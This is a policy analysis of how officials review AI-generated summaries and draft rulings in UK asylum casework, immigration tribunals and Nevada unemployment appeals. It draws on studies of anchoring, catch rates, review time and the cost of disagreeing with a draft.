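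Senior managers told the inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally. But in a survey that drew 262 responses, about 84% of the caseworkers who answered believed that senior managers put quantity first. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but managers did raise the productivity target without any matching push on quality, which supports the caseworkers' account.

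The backlog fell below 50,000 cases in November 2025, a gain for people who would otherwise have kept waiting. But when Home Office staff re-examined 47 decisions to grant asylum, they found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence and were likely to be incorrect. Staff drew this sample from only 348 cases, and Tuckett calls the review a limited exercise. The result therefore can't be applied to all of the roughly 34,500 grants in 2025, although *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian paper ZurZeit, does so. The sample also included no refusals, so it can't show how many people the Home Office wrongly refused.

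Time limits can also keep facts out of the transcript that the model summarises. Home Office rules introduced in 2023 allowed two hours for an interview, and more than 80% of the caseworkers surveyed thought this was too short. The Home Office says that a later interview model allows up to three hours. In the files they examined, inspectors found caseworkers asking claimants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. If an interviewer cuts the man off before he mentions his cousin, even a perfect summary of the transcript will omit the threat.

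Many caseworkers are also new to the job. Annual staff turnover was about 42% between April 2024 and May 2025, and people typically left after about 11 months. In 2023, the Home Office hired hundreds of caseworkers without testing them for the skills the work requires. Inexperienced caseworkers probably gain the most from a summary or a quick answer about policy, but, like the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, they have less knowledge to help them recognise a bad one.

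If summaries save 23 minutes per case, a caseworker could use that time to study the hardest part of the claim, unless managers expect her to decide more cases instead. The policy search tool became available to all caseworkers in the same month that managers raised productivity targets, though the timing doesn't prove that one led to the other.

Some caseworkers may have used AI for more than the approved tools allow. ZurZeit quotes Tuckett as saying that inspectors found signs of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. A caseworker who has a chatbot write the reasons for a refusal is reviewing a full draft, which the Home Office's assurances about its two approved tools don't cover.

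### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

Claimants whom the Home Office refuses can generally appeal to an independent tribunal. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges there have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and may use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. Copilot can index the parties' evidence, summarise each side's case, create a timeline and list the issues in dispute. Judges can then use that list to fill in a decision template. They may not use Copilot for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the decision. They must deliver it within two weeks of the hearing. The tribunals had a record 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, nearly double the number a year earlier.

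The courts service says the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* also reports a trial of transcription in these tribunals. A judge who dictates her decision has already worked out her reasons, so the transcript is unlikely to anchor them. A case outline is more likely to anchor her, because she may read it before she has heard from anyone. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, who heads the tribunals, said that this work comes ready-made and that judges arrive at hearings better prepared. But a judge who begins with an outline may also arrive with a view of the case taken from it. Unlike a caseworker with only a transcript, though, she can question the claimant at the hearing and change her mind.

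The Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, has remarked that lawyers could use closed tools such as Copilot for summarising. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*, the tribunal's reason was that these tools don't put confidential documents in the public domain. The remark doesn't settle whether a summary is complete enough for a judge to rely on.

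### When a list of disputed issues becomes analysis

The rule against using Copilot for analysis assumes that listing the issues comes before analysing them. This is reasonable if the parties have already set out their disagreements. Suppose the Home Office refused the man's claim because it didn't believe police had detained him, and his lawyer challenges that finding in writing and raises the cousin's threat as a separate ground. Copying those two points into a list would be clerical work, and the judge could check the list against two short documents.

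It becomes analysis when the model has to find the issues in the evidence. If the man has no lawyer and mentions his cousin's threat only in a witness statement, someone must recognise that the threat could be a separate reason to grant asylum, and work out whether the Home Office accepts that the cousin made it. If the model treats the threat as background and leaves it off the list, the decision template will have no heading for it, and the judge could write a careful decision on every listed issue without considering the threat.

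The wording of an issue can also affect what the judge looks for. If she is asked to decide "whether the appellant is credible", she has reason to look for inconsistencies throughout his account. If the issue is "whether police detained the appellant after the protest", she can focus on the evidence about that event, and might find that he was telling the truth about it even if he was confused about other dates. Neither wording decides the appeal, but whoever chooses between them has to judge what matters in it.

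The judge could reduce this risk by showing both parties the list at the start of the hearing and asking what is missing. A claimant with a lawyer would then have a good chance of correcting the list. A claimant without one might not realise that the cousin mattered legally, so the judge would still have to read his statement herself.

Judges may also use Copilot after writing a decision, to check whether it has missed anything in the evidence or arguments. This order is safer, and the tool might remind the judge of the cousin. But if Copilot compares the decision with its own summary of the evidence, and that summary omits the threat, the check will not flag the threat as missing.

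## Drafted rulings on unemployment appeals in Nevada

Judges in the UK's immigration tribunals may not use Copilot for analysis, but Nevada's employment department has adopted a Google tool that analyses an appeal over unemployment benefits, recommends an outcome and drafts the whole ruling. An appeals referee, the official who hears and decides the appeals, then reviews the draft and signs it. Officials' estimates of how long drafting and review take can be used to work out when the tool saves time and how much time it leaves for checking.

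### From the pandemic backlog to the 2026 rollout

In April 2020, Nevada estimated that 30% of its workforce was unemployed, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* reports that weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. Claimants and officials made mistakes, many cases ended in appeals, and by 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting.

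The department began working with Google in September 2023, and a state board approved the contract in August 2024. The tool would search a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and draft a ruling from what it found. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* quoted the department's estimate that a referee took three hours on average to write a decision, and that the tool took five minutes.

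Most of the backlog was gone before the tool could have helped. It had fallen to just over 10,000 by summer 2024, and soon after the board approved the contract, the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it was below 5,000.

Accounts conflict on whether referees were already using the tool in 2025. In May of that year, the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the tool had made the process much faster, as if it were already in use. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, reports results from the tool. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* says that the department was only about to start using it, because its accuracy had been lower than the department wanted. The Associated Press carried that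 story on 10 March 2026, according to the copy in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The 2025 results may therefore come from tests or a limited trial, so they are weak evidence about routine use.

The delay came from testing on old appeals, in which the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents in a case. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that the department had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The department deserves credit for waiting. It also dropped a separate AI invoice project that had not delivered the promised benefits.

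The reported cost rose in the meantime. Gizmodo described a $1 million contract, and Edelman's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal note, put it at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, and the department had spent about $1.1 million of it. The later figure may cover more than the original contract did, so the increase isn't necessarily all overspending.

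In spring 2026, Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, wrote in a Nevada Independent opinion piece, *Wrong answers, faster*, that the department had rolled out the tool. The piece relies largely on the figures from March and gives no results from live cases. Little seems to have been published since then about how often referees change the drafts.

### What the referee knows before reading the draft

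The referee holds the hearing by video, and both sides present evidence and testimony. Software transcribes the hearing, and the tool uses the transcript, the documents and the relevant law to draft a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, along with its analysis. If the referee agrees with the draft, they sign and issue it. Otherwise they revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

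The referee who signs the ruling apparently also held the hearing. "They were there," Stanfield told Route Fifty, adding that referees therefore know what to look for. The March 2026 report also describes the same referee conducting the hearing and signing the ruling. Earlier accounts mention only a state employee or at least one referee checking the draft, and none cites a rule that the same person must do both. The department could presumably reassign a draft if the original referee were ill or overloaded.

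Suppose a shop dismisses a cashier for leaving early. She says her supervisor gave permission, and the supervisor denies it. A referee who heard them both and believed the cashier has good reason to object to a draft that sides with the supervisor. The disability appeals officer knows the claimant only from the file, so she has no impression from a hearing to check the draft against.

Hearing the case gives the referee some protection against anchoring on the draft, but she would be better protected if she also recorded her conclusion before seeing it. Social Security judges have to do this when they write instructions for their decision writers, whereas a Nevada referee can finish the hearing undecided and adopt the draft's conclusion. Recording a conclusion first wouldn't protect her completely, since some participants in Cheng's medical experiment abandoned correct answers after reading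 an incorrect analysis.

Referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision and may forget details in that time, so it helps if a draft arrives soon after the hearing. But referees can remember only what came up at the hearing. If a cashier submitted a text message from her supervisor and nobody discussed it, a draft that omits the message could seem consistent with what the referee remembers. The tool made this kind of error in testing when it failed to use all the documents.

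The hearing also does little to help a referee check unfamiliar law. Stanfield says referees won't have to research the law as intensively, and that the tool can find rules they may never have seen. This is useful, but a referee who has never seen a rule may not know that it has an exception or that another rule applies. Like the Los Angeles caseworkers, she would have little basis for doubting a plausible answer. She could open the cited law to see whether it exists and what it covers, but she would need to do legal research to find a rule the draft should have cited.

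The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation says the tool frees referees to assess the credibility of witnesses. But to recommend an outcome in the cashier's case, the model has to accept one account or treat the disagreement as irrelevant. The referee then reviews a provisional judgment on credibility that the model based only on a transcript.

The Nevada Independent reports that a second state worker will also be involved, but doesn't explain that person's role. A second reader could catch mistakes, but only if they do more than repeat the referee's check. In Skitka's flight experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors.

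### When a draft saves time

By 2026, officials said that writing a decision by hand took from 10 minutes to several hours, depending on the case. Generating a draft with the model still took five minutes, but a spokesperson said review could add 10 to 30 minutes.

| Time by hand | With a 10-minute review | With a 30-minute review | Review must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 5 min longer | 25 min longer | 5 min |
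| 30 min | 15 min saved | 5 min longer | 25 min |
| 1 h | 45 min saved | 25 min saved | 55 min |
| 3 h | 2 h 45 min saved | 2 h 25 min saved | 2 h 55 min |
| 8 h | 7 h 45 min saved | 7 h 25 min saved | 7 h 55 min |

The last column is the manual time minus five minutes for drafting. A referee can do other work while the model runs, so if only her time counts, the limit is the full manual time. The tool still saves her no time on a 10-minute case if she spends 10 minutes reviewing the draft. It helps with such cases only if the review is shorter than the department's estimate.

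Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the department would get the time savings it wanted only if review was "very cursory". This is right for simple cases but too strong for long ones. If a decision takes three hours by hand, a referee could spend two hours checking the draft and still finish 55 minutes sooner. The department could therefore get much of the benefit by using the tool only for longer cases and letting referees take their time. Omissions are also hardest to spot in those cases.

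The department earlier reported far less time for checking. In 2025, Stanfield said the tool took two minutes and the referee another three to five. At that speed, the tool would save three to five minutes even on a 10-minute case. The reduction claimed in the award submission is up to 75%, which would cut three hours to 45 minutes. Cutting three hours to five minutes would be a 97% reduction. The 75% figure refers in different places to response time, turnaround and case preparation, which may explain some of the mismatch. For a claimant, turnaround also includes the wait for a hearing, and a faster draft doesn't shorten the hearing.

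### How much of the transcript fits into the review

At a speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, an hour-long hearing produces a transcript of 9,000 words. An average adult would take about 38 minutes to read it, which is longer than the longest review the department expects. A referee who spent no time on the draft, the documents or the law could read about an eighth of the transcript in Stanfield's five minutes, about a quarter in 10 minutes and just under four-fifths in 30.

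Some hearings last five hours, according to Stanfield, and the transcript of one would take more than three hours to read. A referee who was present doesn't need to read it all and can look up the passages that matter. Links from the draft to the transcript would make this faster. The award submission describes the tool as transparent but doesn't mention such links.

Before the tool, referees had to go back through the transcript to write the decision. Some of the time the tool saves was spent on typing and legal research, which a referee can give up without missing evidence. But some was spent rereading testimony, when she might notice an answer whose importance she missed at the hearing. The department's figures don't separate the two.

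### A success rate that staff decide

The contract required a 90% success rate, which according to The Nevada Independent means that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. The state wants the true accuracy to be a bit higher. But a rate based on staff approval can overstate accuracy, because it counts wrong drafts as correct when staff miss the errors.

If the workers read the draft before forming their own view, it could anchor them in the test just as it might in live use. Suppose they never reject a correct draft and catch half of the wrong ones. If the tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, they would reject 10 drafts and approve 90, and the tool would pass. Less careful workers would approve more of the wrong drafts and so give the same tool a higher score.

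Using old appeals might have reduced this problem, since a referee had already decided each one without the tool. If the workers compared the draft's outcome with the original ruling, the draft couldn't have influenced the benchmark. It's unclear from the public accounts whether they did this or only read the drafts and judged them. Even a comparison of outcomes could overstate the tool's ability. If referees had upheld the department in 70% of the old cases, a tool that always upheld it would match 70% of the rulings without weighing any evidence. The original rulings would also contain some mistakes, and a draft can reach the right outcome for the wrong reasons.

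The department had run dozens of tests by September 2024 and continued testing afterwards. A sample of that size also gives only a rough estimate of the approval rate. If workers approved 45 of 50 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Gizmodo cites a study by researchers at Yale and Stanford in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools answered legal research questions in 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about a newer system that drafts one type of ruling.

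### Wrong decisions in 100 appeals

The table shows the results of the error formula for 100 appeals, assuming that referees never make a correct draft wrong. In the second column, the 90% success rate is treated as the tool's true accuracy, so 10 drafts are wrong. In the last two columns, it is treated as an approval rate, assuming that staff in the test caught the same share of errors as referees do in live use.

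| Catch rate | Wrong decisions signed if 10 drafts are wrong | Wrong drafts if staff approved 90 | Wrong decisions signed in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 33% | 6.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 8 | 50 | 40 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, and Sewell's staff, who had found the wrong citations and missing documents, would probably have noticed a tool that was wrong half the time. The middle rows are plausible enough to matter. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught about a third of the wrong drafts, even though they knew their subject. Referees who heard the case themselves might do much better, but nobody has published their catch rate.

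Referees may also make some correct drafts wrong. If they did this to 2% of the 90 correct drafts in the second column, they would add about 1.8 wrong decisions, almost as many as the two they would correct at a catch rate of 20%.

These figures should be compared with the old process, because referees also make mistakes when they write their own decisions. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as a human. If 10% of drafts contained errors and referees caught a third of them, about 7% of decisions would still be wrong. That would be about as accurate as referees working alone if they got 8% of appeals wrong, and much faster. If they got only 3% wrong, the tool would more than double the number of wrong decisions. The department hasn't published an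 error rate for either process.

Investigating disagreements between referees and the tool is a good way to find the tool's faults, but it could lower the catch rate. A referee who changes a draft has to rewrite it and may expect questions, whereas nobody follows up when a referee signs a wrong draft. Driscoll argues that referees who keep rejecting drafts will know they have become the bottleneck. This is a prediction about a new workplace, but the department could test it by also investigating a random sample of accepted drafts.

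Errors that referees miss could also reappear in later drafts. The database includes previous appeals, and according to the award submission, referees' decisions and feedback will be used to refine the tool. If the department adds signed rulings to the database without checking them again, the tool may copy a mistake one referee overlooked into drafts for other cases. The next referee would then see a wrong draft that matches past decisions.

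### Facts that a court may be unable to correct

Claimants can challenge a ruling in district court, but Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that the court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. She warned that if a referee signs a draft containing an invented fact, the court may be unable to overturn the decision.

An invented fact might be one of the easier mistakes to challenge, because the claimant can point out that nothing in the transcript supports it. The cashier would have more trouble if the draft relied on her supervisor's testimony and left out the text message. That testimony would support the finding, and the court would be reluctant to decide for itself which of them was telling the truth. As with the prosecutors' findings in Harris County, the court would defer to a judgment that the person who signed the ruling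 may never have made.

The two faults from the tests could therefore have different consequences. Courts are generally freer to correct a mistake of law than a mistake of fact, so a claimant with a lawyer might get a wrong citation corrected. A missed document affects the facts, and the referee's review may be the last full check of those.

Claimants may not know to look for either fault. Their consent isn't required for the tool to be used, and Driscoll writes that they can't opt out and that it is unclear whether the department will tell them about it. State Senator Dina Neal objects to the lack of consent and plans another bill on AI oversight. Telling the cashier that a model had drafted the ruling, and which documents it had used, would give her a way to notice that the message was missing.

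### The department's case for speed

Sewell's stated aim is for eligible people to get their benefits. Someone who has lost a job may be unable to pay the rent while an appeal is pending, so even a correct decision can do serious harm if it arrives months late. The department can't easily clear a backlog by hiring, since Stanfield says referees are specialists who need to know both state and federal law.

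By a rough estimate, the tool could cut referees' work on appeals by more than half in another crisis. At three hours each, writing decisions for 40,000 appeals would take 120,000 hours, or about 67 years of work for one referee at 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing drafts for 30 minutes each, the longest the department expects, would take about 11 years. If each hearing lasted an hour, the hearings would add another 22 years either way, so the total would fall from 89 years to 33.

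The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation also claims that the tool makes decisions more consistent and therefore more equitable, but gives no figures. As with the surgeons' answers to patients, consistency helps only if the drafts follow a sound standard.

The pandemic backlog had subsided by the 2026 rollout, so the department could let referees spend an hour on a complicated draft and still save time over writing it by hand. State Senator Skip Daly worries that referees will instead grow comfortable with the tool and rely on it. A new surge of claims would make this more likely, because referees would have less time for each draft and would have seen more drafts that turned out to be fine.

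## How caseload, review time and fluency change the outcome

If claims surged again, Nevada's referees would have less time for each draft, but they would still have heard each case themselves. Utah judges who approve search warrants, by contrast, know only what the police have written. The table compares the main cases on these points, and "not known" marks a gap in the published evidence.

| Reviewers | Author of the draft | Time per case | Own view before the draft | Cost of disagreeing | Measured result |
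|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance caseworkers, Los Angeles | Model | 37 s (typical question) | None recorded | Nothing extra | Caught 18.5% of wrong suggestions |
| Physicians, simulated inbox | Model | Not known | None recorded | Editing or rewriting a reply | Caught about a third of wrong drafts |
| Eye surgeons, India | Model | 28 s (average) | None recorded | About 29 s more | Left 76% of drafts unchanged |
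| Law students, debt cases | Model, with quotations | Up to 10 min | None recorded | Nothing extra | Caught most wrong recommendations |
| Utah judges, warrants | Police officer | 2 min 50 s (median approval) | None recorded | Giving a reason | Approved 93% on first submission |
| Harris County judges | Prosecutor | Not known | Not known | Writing findings, or signing the defence's | Adopted 96% of findings word for word |
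| Social Security judges | Staff writer | 2 h 34 min to 3 h 36 min (from targets, with hearing) | Yes, in written instructions | Not known | Not known |
| UK asylum caseworkers | Model (summary only) | About 49 min on the transcript | Only if they read the transcript first | Searching the transcript | Not known |
| Nevada referees | Model | 10 to 30 min (expected) | Yes, from the hearing | Revising the ruling, then an investigation | Not known |

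The surgeons spent an estimated 29 seconds longer on drafts they changed than on drafts they left unchanged. They averaged 28 seconds per draft overall and 50 on the 34 they changed, so they must have averaged about 21 on the other 110.

The catch rates all come from experiments, where researchers knew which drafts were wrong. Nobody has published a catch rate for the Social Security judges or the Nevada referees, who seem best placed to resist a bad draft. The rows also differ in too many ways to show what causes a high catch rate. The law students had more time than the caseworkers, but they also had recent training and links to the evidence. Experiments would need to change one of these factors at a time to separate their effects.

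### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The paper predicts this where reviewers or their organisations answer for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and an open group of people can easily submit more. Utah's warrant system nearly fits this description, with about 27 officers for every judge. But judges took only about two minutes over a warrant in 1980, so the volume of electronic applications can't fully explain cursory review.

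A drafting tool can create the same pressure inside an agency. An official who needs three hours to write a decision finishes fewer than three in an eight-hour day. If she reviews drafts instead, at 30 minutes each, she can finish 16. If managers send her 24 a day, either the queue grows by eight cases a day or she cuts each review to 20 minutes. The agency's monthly figures will show a growing queue but probably not shorter reviews.

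O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each model-written note. At 20 consultations a day, that would add up to an hour and a half of editing.

### Experiments with more and less time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time helps people reject wrong advice. In the first of two experiments on predicting which students would pass a class, 47 online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to consider each of a model's predictions and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the 36 predictions, choosing cases that trained workers should have been able to judge for themselves. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

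Workers rejected only about 10% of the other 28 predictions, however long they had, although seven of the 28 were wrong. Even if every prediction they rejected was wrong, they would have caught no more than about 40% of these errors. More time seems to have helped only when the workers knew enough to recognise the mistake.

The evidence is thin because each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. Collins notes that the trend barely reaches statistical significance and that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. He also suspects a mistake in the 10% figure because it is so low.

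In the second experiment, with 479 workers, the researchers allowed more time for predictions the model was less sure about. The workers could also see three facts about each student that the model lacked.

| Group | Time when the model was unsure | Accuracy when it was unsure and wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction shown | 25 s | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Equal time for every prediction | 17.5 s | 36.4% | 61.5% |
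| Time set at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the model was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown | 25 s | 43.8% | 61.9% |

When the model was wrong and unsure, the extra seconds alone raised workers' accuracy by about one point. Workers did clearly better only when they also saw a confidence label showing that the model was unsure. The label may account for most of that improvement, but no group saw it without the extra time.

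Workers given less time for the model's confident predictions agreed with 84% of them, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random time. This was unexpected, because hurried workers should have followed these predictions more often. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that getting long pauses only for doubtful predictions made the model look worse than it was.

Collins objected to calling this anchoring bias, noting that overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group. His objection matters when judging the worker, but it matters less to the person whose case it is, because an appeals officer who follows a wrong draft for sensible reasons still signs a wrong decision.

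In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they were under time pressure for half the images. Their estimates improved overall with the AI, though practice could explain some of the gain. But in about 7% of cases, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon an assessment they had previously got right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

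Researchers often measure such influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They describe this as anchoring. But they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about half is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, so the weight alone doesn't show that the experts relied on the AI too much, and the overturned assessments are better evidence of harm.

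Other results conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it reduced reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the increase as well established. In its study, 20 people had one hour to do coding tasks with AI tools and another 20 had four hours. The study assumes that any valid measure of reliance will be higher in the one-hour group, so it can't be used as evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

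People sometimes defer more to an AI when they have or take longer to decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes research in which people with longer to decide were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but, if anything, tended to follow wrong advice more often.

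### Why more time may not reach the error

A reviewer can spend extra time on the draft without opening the file. The three-page draft in the disability appeal has about 750 words, which an average adult reads in just over three minutes. With ten minutes, the officer could read it three times. Rereading might reveal a clumsy sentence or an inconsistent date, but the officer would have to open the file to find the specialist's letter on page 112.

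Reading the file in order, she would need almost two hours to reach that letter, so giving her 30 minutes instead of ten would make no difference. If she read the draft and then picked pages at random, a 30-minute review would give her about an 18% chance of finding the letter, and an hour-long review about 39%. She would do much better by looking first for letters from specialists, which takes a minute or two if the file has a good index. A minimum review time would therefore help more if the agency also told reviewers what to open.

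### The cost of disagreement

An official can often approve a draft with one click, but changing it may mean writing new reasons, explaining the change to a supervisor and falling behind her target. Nevada estimates that writing a decision by hand takes three hours. At that rate, one complete rewrite takes as long as six 30-minute reviews.

Dell’Acqua’s *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of how effort affects checking. A reviewer can either spend effort checking a case, which guarantees a correct decision, or follow the machine without effort. She checks only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a share of the value she places on a correct decision. If that share is 5%, she won't check a draft that she thinks is 97% likely to be right.

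The model has no separate cost for disagreeing, but it is easy to add one. Let *C* be the cost of checking, *D* the cost of replacing a wrong draft and *e* the chance that the draft is wrong. She always pays *C* when she checks, but pays *D* only if she finds an error. Checking is then worthwhile when:

*e* × (1 − *D*) > *C*

With *C* at 5% and no burden from disagreeing, she checks drafts that are more than 5% likely to be wrong. If the burden of a rewrite offsets half the value of a correct decision, the threshold rises to 10%, and if it offsets three-quarters, to 20%. A burdensome rewrite can therefore discourage her from looking for errors as well as from correcting those she finds. Real officials don't calculate like this, and many will check drafts out of professional pride or concern for the claimant, but the incentive still discourages checking.

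The emissions experiment fits this reasoning, since workers missed more wrong figures when they had to type in replacements. It would be useful to repeat the test with officials who have to rewrite a page of reasons.

An agency could make it easier for officers to disagree with a draft by counting rewrites toward their targets, or by letting them return a wrong draft with one sentence of explanation. It could also have the model draft the opposite outcome on request, but officers could accept the second draft as carelessly as the first.

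### Deciding before seeing the draft

In Rastogi's second experiment, when the model was unsure and wrong, workers who saw its prediction at the start scored about 24 points lower than those who saw none, although both groups had 25 seconds. The prediction helped workers in other cases, so ideally a reviewer would form her own view first and then use the draft to improve it.

Making a judgment before seeing the model's suggestion seems to offer some protection against wrong suggestions. In Cheng's medical experiment, where participants answered first, wrong analyses turned 10.3% of right answers into wrong ones. The comparable figure was about 51% among the Los Angeles caseworkers, who saw the suggestion with the question. The tasks and people were too different to attribute the whole gap to whether participants answered first. The protection is also incomplete, since Rosbach's pathologists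 sometimes gave up correct assessments too.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice takes time and doesn't always improve accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment that compared AI advice given before and after people made an initial decision. Under time pressure, people who got the advice first were faster and about as accurate as those who decided first. For an emergency doctor, the time saved may matter more than an independent first opinion.

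How much time an officer loses by deciding before she reads the draft depends on how much of the file she would otherwise have read. The 140-page file takes nearly two and a half hours to read in full. If the agency expects her to read it all anyway, deciding first adds only the few minutes she needs to write down her view. If the agency expects the draft to replace most of that reading, deciding first removes most of the time saved. An agency that finds deciding first too slow probably wasn't expecting its officers to read the whole file.

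Officials may also resent having to give their own view before they see each draft. Clinicians at Stanford reported a lighter task load with drafted replies, even though they saved no time, and the extra step might take away some of that relief. Resentful officials could also write "refuse" after a glance at the file, and their own hasty guess would then anchor them. A Social Security judge's instructions are harder to fake because they must give the evidence for each finding, but they also take longer to write.

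### Attention when drafts are usually right

Better drafts give reviewers less reason to check them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways.

Dell'Acqua tested the effect on attention with 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 job applicants to interview based on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three systems whose accuracy he told them in advance. The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

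| Recruiter's AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 s | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 30 s | 75.4% |
| Good | 85% | 74% | 19 s | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 s | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI, a statistically strong difference. But recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI made recruiters more careful, and the good one didn't clearly make them less attentive than usual.

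The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions has much less support. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were in each decision, but the difference was only borderline significant.

If these averages are right, recruiters with the good AI caught about half of its mistakes and overruled about 22% of its correct recommendations, while those with the weaker AI caught about 95% of its mistakes and overruled 31% of its correct recommendations. The 95% figure is hard to believe for recruiters who were wrong 28% of the time on their own, so at least one of the averages must be only approximate.

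Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, compared with the recruiters' 74%. For this task, he would remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them alert. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have influenced them as much as the numbers. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

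Each recruiter in the experiment used one system for about an hour, so the experiment also didn't test how people respond as drafts improve over months. The effects on accuracy were about the same in the first and second halves of the scored applications. These results are better evidence that people respond to what they hear about a system's quality than that their attention fades with experience.

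That may explain why the caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues didn't adjust to the quality of their chatbot. Nobody had told them how accurate the suggestions were, whereas the recruiters were given an accuracy figure and feedback on their first 12 decisions. An agency that announces a 90% success rate may therefore reduce checking before its officials have seen any drafts.

### When better drafts lead to worse decisions

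If the catch rate falls as drafts improve, the number of wrong decisions can rise or fall. The figures in this table are invented and assume that reviewers never introduce errors into a correct draft.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |

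When the number of wrong drafts falls from 200 to 150, reviewers sign more wrong decisions, because their checking slips enough to outweigh the improvement. Once fewer than 80 drafts are wrong, however, reviewers will sign fewer wrong decisions than at the start even if they catch nothing. The risk is greatest for an agency whose drafts have become good enough for reviewers to trust but still contain many errors.

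The catch rate may also fall because the remaining errors are harder to see. Developers can find and fix a wrong citation more easily than a missing letter, since the citation is there to check. Fluency adds to the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and that models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. A reviewer can treat clumsy writing as a reason to look more closely, but she loses that signal once all the drafts read well.

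Claimants who get a wrong draft can be worse protected even when there are fewer wrong decisions overall. Reviewers correct 60% of wrong drafts in the first row but only 10% in the last row, where wrong drafts are far less common.

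## Testing whether a signature records a decision

Courts and regulators sometimes have to find out whether an official checked a draft or only approved it, because in Europe some of the claimant's rights depend on the answer.

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally have to rely on such a law. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

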